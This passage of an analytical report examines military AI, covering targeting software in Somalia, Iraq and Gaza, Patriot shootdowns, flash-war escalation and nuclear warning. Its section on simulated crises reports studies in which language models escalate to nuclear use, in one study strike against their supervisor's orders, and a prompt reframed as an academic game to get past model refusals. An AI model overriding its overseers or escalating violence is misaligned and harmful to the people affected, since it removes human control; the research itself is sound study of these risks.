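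The rules loosened in 2017, nine months before Maven, so Shabibi's "before" period covers both strict and looser rules. Starting the comparison in April 2017 would keep the rules roughly constant but leave few pre-Maven strikes to compare.

Analysts in Somalia also stopped using Maven's first version for a time, so it is very unlikely to have led to the strikes of those months. According to Manson's book, the early models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%.

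The casualty counts are also inconsistent. Shabibi's two minimum counts total 104 deaths in four years, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. Airwars' figure covers only "declared or likely" American actions, so Shabibi's study probably includes some strikes that other forces may have carried out. In early 2020, US Africa Command accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations, according to The Intercept (2020).

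Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia counts do not support that claim, but they are only weak evidence that AI made strikes more harmful.

### Two strikes with a possible link to AI

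In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. They pointed most of their surveillance at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Manson's book describes this detection, and Shabibi connects it with a van carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of the workers died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

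If the connection is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat that vehicle as a threat. A box on a video can't show whether a vehicle is a threat. People made that judgement in the middle of a raid, about a vehicle they would not otherwise have seen. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

The other strike, an American one in Iraq in February 2024, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. That month Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets of a wave of more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

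Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says that when reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" of its use at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of those the technology officer had described. Even a record showing that Maven found the car would not settle whether AI caused the mistake, because the car may have been a lawful target and the mistake may have been failing to notice the man beside it.

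### Gaza

Israel has used software to produce many more targets in Gaza. A system called the Gospel proposes buildings and other sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new machine produced 100 a day.

Another system, Lavender, marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that it had at one stage marked 37,000 Palestinians. One officer, whom Airwars also quotes, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and was only "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours.

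The officers said the short check served mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had examined a sample by hand and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly linked to a militant group. Commanders knew the error rate from this sample and, according to the officers, accepted it.

The army's decision to allow so many bystander deaths per strike probably killed more civilians than misidentification did. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If 100 strikes each killed 15 bystanders, and ten of the strikes were aimed at the wrong man, they would kill 1,510 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent 160 of those deaths, or 11%. The other 1,350 people would still die beside men whom the software had identified correctly. Many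 strikes may have killed fewer bystanders than this, because 15 to 20 was the maximum allowed.

Israel's military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

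Nobody therefore disputes that the systems exist, but the claim that reviews took 20 seconds relies on what officers told journalists. A rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show how long officers spent on one. The army could address that question by publishing how long each file stayed open before approval.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Software much simpler than Maven contributed to deadly mistakes during the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects partly by how they move. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew therefore believed it was coming for them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

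A British military inquiry found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, covering weapons from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which left the crew without wider information about which aircraft were flying where. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The US Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry judged that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

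On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions past some 60 Patriot units. There were therefore millions of chances for a friend to be misidentified as an enemy. At one error in a million, two million chances would produce two errors, and the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the whole campaign. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles that a substantial share of even a very accurate system's alarms would be false.

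These crews had little time to decide, unlike the planners who put the school in Minab on their list. A real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery while they deliberated. Narrower criteria and a working link to other units would have protected the Tornado without requiring the battery's crew to risk their lives by waiting.

### The argument that better information protects civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that many civilians die because an attacker didn't know they were there, so better information should save lives. This is plausible, because a staff that knows about the apartment block beside a launcher can choose a smaller bomb, wait until the launcher moves, or call off the strike. Software that linked the analyst's 2019 note to the targeting record might have saved the school in Minab. Palantir has since added checks to Maven, and a person familiar with them told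 Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies.

Safer strikes can still kill more people in total if there are enough of them. A force that halves civilian deaths per strike but carries out three times as many strikes kills 50% more civilians. Supporters of AI-assisted campaigns could reply that more strikes may end the war sooner, but that claim would also need evidence.

The easiest test of the argument would use old target files. A force could take several hundred, including the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, and run the new checks on them without telling the staff which targets had turned out to be wrong. It could then count the errors the checks caught and the false alarms they raised.

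Comparing real strikes with and without AI would be more convincing, but no such comparison is public. If one strike in seven harms civilians without AI, a study would need about 290 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a fall to one in 14 with AI. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran, which would be enough for a study if somebody had recorded how AI contributed to each strike and then investigated on the ground. The two groups of strikes would also need similar targets and rules, because striking a remote radar site endangers fewer people than striking an office in Tehran.

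### Pace as a cause, and the missing records

Similar mistakes have happened when people had more time and AI had no known role. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still placed the embassy at its old address. In August 2021 American drone operators followed a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a strike that killed ten civilians. They mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack.

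More time therefore helps only if somebody uses it to look for evidence that the target is wrong. In Minab, the pace probably contributed by letting an old error through, although commanders had chosen that pace. In Gaza, it would explain some of the mistaken identities, but not the bystanders' deaths that the army had reportedly agreed to accept. Nobody outside the US military can tell what role pace played in Somalia, because the number of strikes, the rules and the software all changed within a year.

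A few kinds of record would go a long way towards settling the matter.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The full Minab investigation | Whether the school's file carried a warning, and who approved the strike |
| Maven's logs for the first day in Iran | How the software ranked each site, and from what data |
| The time each reviewer spent, and how many targets they rejected | Whether quick approvals were wrong more often than slow ones for similar targets |
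| A list of the strikes in Somalia and Iraq that used AI | Whether those strikes harmed more civilians than others under the same rules |
| Investigations of reported civilian deaths | How many approved targets were wrong |

Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that some of these records may not exist. But the Pentagon does write detailed reports on single strikes. In an article carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023), The Intercept published one for the first time, on a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. Maven had reached Somalia before the strike. If every such report had to name the software the crew and analysts used, researchers could begin to make the comparison that Shabibi could not.

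## Escalation and nuclear risk when both sides move fast

In the campaigns described so far, one side had most of the fast software. If both sides have it, each side's software reacts to the other's automatic reactions, and a clash could grow before either government knows it has begun. The danger is greatest between nuclear powers, whose leaders may have only minutes to judge whether an attack is under way.

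### How a small clash could grow

Imagine that two countries on either side of a strait have each put some of their drones, radars and weapons under automatic control. The times in the table are invented.

| Time | Event | How the other side's software classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A western patrol drone loses its radio link in a storm and drifts over the eastern coast | Intruder |
| 5 seconds | An eastern radar stops searching and starts tracking the drone | Preparation to fire |
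| 15 seconds | Western aircraft jam the radar | Start of an attack |
| 40 seconds | Eastern missile launchers leave their shelters to avoid being caught there | Preparation for a missile strike |
| 90 seconds | Western armed drones head for the launchers | Attack |
| 3 minutes | The east fires the missiles it expects to lose | War |
| 10 minutes | The first reports reach both governments | |

Each side responds in a way that guards against the worst explanation of the other's last move. Neither government has chosen a war, although people on both sides wrote the rules that the software followed. The drone drifted by accident, but the escalation that followed was inadvertent, meaning that each side acted on purpose but crossed thresholds it didn't know the other had set.

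The strength of each response matters as much as its speed. If people approve every response and need five minutes each time, there are two responses in the first ten minutes. If software responds every 30 seconds, there are 20. When each response is 20% stronger than the act it answers, the clash grows by a factor of

1.2² = 1.44 at the human pace, and 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 at the machine pace.

If each response is 20% weaker than the last, 20 exchanges shrink the clash to about 1% of its original size. Fast systems could therefore calm a crisis as quickly as they escalate it. But a commander who may be about to lose a radar has a reason to respond with more force than he received. The two sides may also judge the strength of a response differently. The eastern staff see moving their launchers as defensive, while the western software scores it as a threat.

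A general-purpose model might help here, because it could connect the drone's odd course with the weather report. But the best evidence that the western drone had lost its link is in its own log, which the eastern model can't read.

### The flash crash of 2010

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers people expect from military AI. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices down and up again within about half an hour.

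At 2:32 that afternoon, with investors already nervous, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The fund had previously taken five hours to complete a sale of this size, partly by hand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

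High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. If this trading had doubled the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the algorithm would have raised its sales from 9,000 a minute to 18,000, even though no new investor wanted to buy. In one 14-second stretch, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

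The price of the contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined the trading records in *The Flash Crash* and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

As in the strait, every program did what its owner had asked. The fund's algorithm treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume came from other programs reacting to the algorithm's own selling. Similarly, the eastern software treats jamming as a sign of attack when the jamming is a reaction to its own radar.

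Fighting would be harder to stop and reverse than the market crash was. The exchange could stop everyone from trading at once, but nobody has that power over two armed forces, and a side that paused alone might lose its radars. The exchanges and a regulator also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Casualties also give a government a reason to retaliate, whereas low prices encouraged investors to return and buy.

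The analogy with a stock market flash crash exaggerates the danger in one respect. A trade takes effect at once, but aircraft, ships and most missiles need minutes or hours to arrive, which leaves time for the two sides to talk by telephone. The closest military equivalents are therefore cyber operations, jamming and short-range air defence.

### A wargame with autonomous forces

No known war has started this way, so the evidence comes from games and simulations. In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a wargame whose players commanded both autonomous and crewed systems. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

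The players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A government that switches its missile batteries to automatic fire signals to its opponent that it won't hesitate, but it also removes the people most likely to notice if the opponent backs down. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A destroyer that turns away from the coast may be leaving or may be moving to a better firing position, and a rule based on distance and heading would treat both the same way.

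RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This is plausible, because an enemy can hope the other side will overlook the loss of a drone but not the death of a crew. If so, replacing crews with drones could make an enemy more likely to fire first, even though it would save lives in that exchange. RAND calls its report exploratory, and a single war game can show that speed might cause escalation but not how often it would.

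### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of whether language models escalate. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a summary from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The worst model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human judgements of its answers.

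Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out. The scoring makes such outliers easy to miss. A peaceful step could earn −2 and a nuclear attack 60, so a country that took 30 peaceful steps and then launched a nuclear weapon would score

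30 × (−2) + 60 = 0,

the same as a country that had done nothing. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, in which some of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes in simulations against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the problem.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users could reduce escalation without technical skill. They reran the calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. They ran ten games for each version.

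| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Set the temperature almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

The ten unchanged games contained about six nuclear actions, while the games with the de-escalation request had none. That is encouraging, but ten games is a small sample. Even if each game had a one in four chance of including a nuclear action, ten games would include none about 6% of the time.

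Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their result could also support caution, since a request to win quickly might raise escalation as easily as another request lowered it. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is restrained. The study did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so it can't show whether they were prudent or passive.

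A model's choice of targets can also become more violent as a crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. On the study's own scale, the average civilian harm the models accepted rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A staff that tested such a model only with single questions would miss this increase. Drinkall used ordinary commercial models, though, and a military version might behave better or worse.

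### Deadlines and accidents

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study that bears most directly on speed. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until it had made its own.

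In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply when a scenario had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, beyond the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack. If deadlines made no difference, games with deadlines would show this large an advantage in wins about 3% of the time by chance. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated. If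 the deadline effect is real, it matters for war between fast forces, because an opponent who may strike within minutes imposes a deadline on the other side's advisers.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one. Only that model was told the change was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times it had chosen a less extreme action before an accident escalated it. In one of these cases it had described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Its opponent could observe the strikes but not the intention behind them, just as the eastern software could detect a drone but not its broken link.

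The pairing mattered too. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Claude used one by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. The two pairs played different scenarios, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that testing one side's AI alone would reveal little about how a crisis would develop, because the result also depends on how the other side's AI responds.

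### How much depends on the question

Payne's scenarios encouraged boldness. In some, Payne told a model that its opportunity might not come again. One leader had a risk-tolerant character, and every game produced a winner. A model that launches a nuclear weapon under these conditions may be playing its assigned role well.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much wording alone can change what models recommend. Nine models each advised a country with nuclear weapons on the last move of a game against a country without them. Touchent designed the game so that launching always won and the other country could not retaliate. He presented it as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

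When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. A seemingly administrative instruction thus changed the outcome more than most military facts would. Five of the other models launched in most runs in every language, so changing the language is not a general solution.

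*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a state had to decide how far to escalate. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crises, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but actual use never exceeded 2%. The combined rate also depended on which country the model was advising, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy, and the researchers don't call it bias.

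The models' answers often changed between runs of the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek switched in this way on 42% of the prompts. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

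How can one study find nuclear use in under 2% of answers and another find it in 95% of games? Part of the explanation is that a game offers many chances. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each time. If each of 32 choices had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one would occur in

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines, the rivalry and the need to win. A model that gives safe answers to separate questions could still be dangerous in a long crisis.

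None of these experiments measured what happens when a model advises a real staff. Officers might reject a wild proposal, or they might accept a bad one because its reasoning seemed sound. Comparisons with people are rare. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark has no human answers, though they cite an earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Newer models have also come out since these tests. The simulations therefore can't be used to estimate the probability of war, but they give a headquarters reason to test its own system with its own instructions, many times and against a reacting opponent.

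### Minutes to decide

A land-based ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. Suppose satellites and radars need five minutes to detect and confirm a launch, officers need five to reach and brief the president, and an order to fire back needs five to take effect. The president then has 15 minutes to decide if the missile is land-based, and none if it comes from a submarine and takes 15 minutes to arrive. These limits apply only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land.

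Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen, as the World Economic Forum (2018) recounts. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missiles, and they eventually reported five. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. But Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars showed none. He reported a false alarm to his superiors. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

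Petrov's reasoning can be put into numbers. Say that tension is so high that an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, and that only 1% of real attacks, but 90% of false alarms, would show so few missiles. The chance that this alarm is real falls to

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 1.1%.

Petrov's story suggests that it helped to have someone who knew what a real attack should look like and had a second source to check. That is a narrower lesson than the one people often draw, that a human must stay in the process. A program with the same rule and radar data could have reached Petrov's conclusion. A different officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine, although his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

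The rule could also fail, because an enemy that wanted to kill the leadership before a larger attack might open with five missiles. A person or a good general model might recognise this alarm as a new kind of case, but neither could be sure within a few minutes.

### Strikes on shared radars and command posts

A fast conventional campaign can make a nuclear alarm more believable. American early-warning satellites detect the heat of large missiles whatever warheads they carry, so they help defend bases from conventional attack as well as warn of a nuclear one. An enemy may want to blind them to weaken the defense of those bases, but Washington would also lose part of its nuclear warning. Command posts and communications can also serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to connect command across its forces includes linking it with nuclear command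 and communications.

When Iran hit American radars and satellite communications in the Gulf, the United States did not have to consider whether a nuclear strike would follow, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. If China or the United States attacked the other's radars and satellite communications, the country under attack would have to consider that possibility. Under its published policy, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to an attack that would undermine its nuclear forces' ability to respond. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Damage to one radar leaves most of a country's warning system intact, but the loss of many within hours would be harder to interpret.

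AI makes that more likely by raising the number of targets a force can strike in a day. If 2% of the targets also served nuclear forces, the enemy would lose 20 such sites in a campaign that struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the scale of the first day in Iran. At 100 targets a day, it would lose only two in that time, and the attacker would have time to stop or to explain that it had no nuclear intentions.

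An attacker may strike a radar without knowing that it also provides warning of nuclear attack. An algorithm that ranks strikes against air defences will rank the radar by the aircraft it can detect, unless somebody has recorded its role in nuclear warning. A general-purpose model with access to intelligence reports could identify that role and alert the staff. This is one of the clearer ways that combining the two kinds of AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. The staff would still have to spare the radar while it continued to guide missiles at their own aircraft.

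### A summary that shapes the decision

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI with no connection to the missiles could still influence such a decision because, as RAND has pointed out, it could advise people on escalation.

Suppose a language model had summarised the 1983 alarm for the Soviet leader. It might have written that satellites had detected five American launches with high confidence and that the first missile would land in 25 minutes. Or it might have written that one satellite system had reported five launches, that no radar had confirmed them, and that a first strike would probably involve hundreds. Both summaries would fit the same data. The leader would have made the decision in either case, but the first summary would have had him deciding how to respond to an attack rather than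 whether there was one.

The first summary also sets a deadline, the condition that made GPT-5.2 so aggressive in Payne's games. If an aide then asked the same model for options, its answer might change from one run to the next. Generating ten answers and showing the leader where they disagree would reveal that instability and take only seconds more. It would not reveal a false satellite report, because all ten answers would rely on that report.

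Time pressure makes the problem worse. Johnson's CSIS article cites studies in which people deferred to machines more as a situation became more stressful and hurried. Johnson also notes that an AI would have to learn from simulations because real data on nuclear crises is lacking. Developers have very few real nuclear attacks or recorded false alarms to train a model on, so its stated confidence about such an event would deserve less trust than its confidence about a truck in an orchard.

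### Why faster analysis might help

AI could also give leaders more time. If software cuts confirmation and briefing from ten minutes to four in the earlier example, the president has 21 minutes instead of 15 to decide about the land-based missile, and six instead of none to decide about the submarine-launched one. An opponent could take those minutes back by launching from closer, but not by using better software, which doesn't make a missile fly faster. The case for speed is therefore stronger here than in a conventional campaign, where commanders tend to use the time they save for more strikes.

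Better analysis could also help before any alarm. A general model might connect a reported launch with an announced space flight, or recognize a sun angle that had caused the satellite to give false warnings before. Over several days, it might find the fuel deliveries and troop movements that distinguish an exercise from preparations for war. As with the AI checkers in a targeting cell, these benefits depend on information from sources other than the alarm.

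*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that automation bias may become less likely as armed forces gain experience with AI. That is reasonable for tools officers use every day, but less convincing for nuclear warning, where an officer may serve a whole career without seeing a real attack. Exercises can provide some of the missing experience, especially if they include false alarms that the software reports as high-confidence.

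The article mainly argues that stability will depend on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in return. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea doesn't have to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive, so its leaders can wait to see whether the alarm is real. An enemy also has little to gain from striking first, however quickly it can plan the strike with software. This is the best reason to doubt that faster machines will lead to nuclear war. It also fits Weisiger's view that even a perfect intelligence would not make victory easy.

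A submarine-based nuclear deterrent works only while the submarines stay hidden and somebody with authority survives to give them orders. If a country has four submarines at sea and an enemy has an independent 10% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If AI improves the search so that the chance of finding each is 50%, the chance of finding all four rises to one in 16. If one new detection method could find all four together, the chances would no longer be independent, and adding a fifth submarine would help very little.

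## Why militaries favour speed and what could keep people in charge

A government with hidden missile submarines can wait for better information. In most other kinds of fighting, its officers worry that the enemy will not wait, which gives them a reason to drop checks to act faster, even when they would rather keep them.

### A game about checking

Two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to keep careful human checks on their military AI. The scores are invented. A country that drops its checks loses 2 points through its own mistakes. If both drop them, each loses 3 points instead, because a clash can grow before anyone stops it. A country that keeps its checks while the other drops them loses 5 points, because its opponent acts first. The table gives A's score first.

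| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps checks | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A drops checks | −2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Both countries do best if both keep their checks. But if A expects B to drop them, A should drop its own and lose 3 points instead of 5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If A thinks there is a chance *p* that B will keep its checks, A loses less by keeping its own when

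5(1 − p) < 2p + 3(1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

So A keeps its checks only if it thinks B will probably do the same, which A can't easily verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos B has, but not whether an officer studied a target for ten minutes or ten seconds.

The game is harsher if the faster country also gains something, say 5 points for acting first. A country that alone drops its checks then scores 3, so each country drops its checks whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with −3 when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it because each side would gain by breaking a promise to keep its checks.

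Both versions assume that speed wins. Suppose instead that acting first moves only 1 point from the slower country to the faster one. If B drops its checks, A loses 1 point by keeping its own and 3 by dropping them. If B keeps its checks, A loses nothing by keeping its own and 1 point by dropping them. A should therefore keep its checks whatever B does, even without a treaty.

The value of speed depends on the task. In the earlier planning example, removing human review sped up a cyber operation far more than a long-range missile strike. An armed force that treats every task like missile defence gives up many of its checks for very little benefit.

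### Speed in American policy

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assumed that speed wins, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI does what its operators intend. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made that speed a primary criterion for buying them. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" should be removed, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

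Militaries can adopt new models quickly without fighting faster, since an officer can use a month-old model and still take an hour over each target. But Hegseth also ordered monthly figures on "operational cycle-time" for seven leading projects, including Agent Network, along with measures of how much people use AI and what it does for their missions. He did not order a count of the wrong recommendations that reviewers catch or miss, so project managers will probably focus on speed.

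President Trump followed on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum and told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct them, and orders standard testing methods within 120 days. The privacy group EPIC's harsher title, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), therefore goes too far. However, the memorandum does not limit how many recommendations one person may have to check.

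Trump justified the hurry partly by saying that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum gives no evidence for this claim. In the stag hunt, a president who believes it fears that the other side won't cooperate, and so puts *p* well below one half.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine now contains the same reasoning. Bloomberg reviewed a revision that the military approved in April but did not publish, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to a new chapter on the future, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also predicts a shift from people starting each action (in the loop) to AI starting it while people monitor (on the loop). It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious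 moral and legal problems and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be true today and doesn't contradict the chapter, which is about later systems.

In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a concept. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth's staff have until October 2027 to prepare for it, and that some of the budget powers he wants may need legislation.

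### Chinese ambitions and Chinese worries

Chinese officers write of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is part of sensing, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon". In 2016 Chen Hanghui, a writer in the People's Liberation Army, described a coming "battlefield singularity", when people can no longer keep up with combat and commanders have to leave most decisions to machines. Allen and Husain's hyperwar article made much the same prediction a year later. Neither prediction is official policy, and other Chinese military writers doubt that AI is reliable enough or that their forces have the data to train it.

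The Chinese government has also warned of dangers from military AI, including miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. Its December 2021 position paper urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. This may be partly self-serving, because a country that thinks it is behind benefits when the leading country slows down. But the stag hunt requires only that China would prefer a world in which both sides check, whatever its motives.

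China and the United States form their views of each other partly from published documents. Within three weeks of Trump's memorandum, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) described it as an instruction to the US military and intelligence services to speed up their use of AI. Chinese planners who read this have reason to expect fewer American checks, just as Americans who read Chen have reason to expect fewer Chinese ones.

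### Matching recommendations to reviewers

Some safeguards cause so little delay that a force could adopt them whatever its rival does. One is to let the software issue a new recommendation only when a reviewer is free. In the earlier example, 20 people who needed ten minutes for each check could handle 120 recommendations an hour. Three shifts of 20 could therefore properly check 2,880 a day. American forces struck about 342 targets a day in Iran, and those 60 reviewers could have checked enough recommendations to sustain that rate if one in eight had led to a strike. On these numbers, this limit would hardly have slowed the bombing, even though the software would have issued recommendations much more slowly.

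A cap fails if the software chooses the 120 badly. A commander can also restore the old pace by deciding that a proper check takes only two minutes. Someone outside the targeting cell should therefore set the minimum time, and the cap should rise only when the cell gets more reviewers or shows that it can catch planted errors faster. A cap is useless in missile defence because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive.

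### Limits set in advance

A commander can also restrict what a fast system may do before switching it on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, sets out limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. For example, a group of drones might be allowed to attack only warships, inside a square of sea 20 kilometres across, for 30 minutes, and no more than four times.

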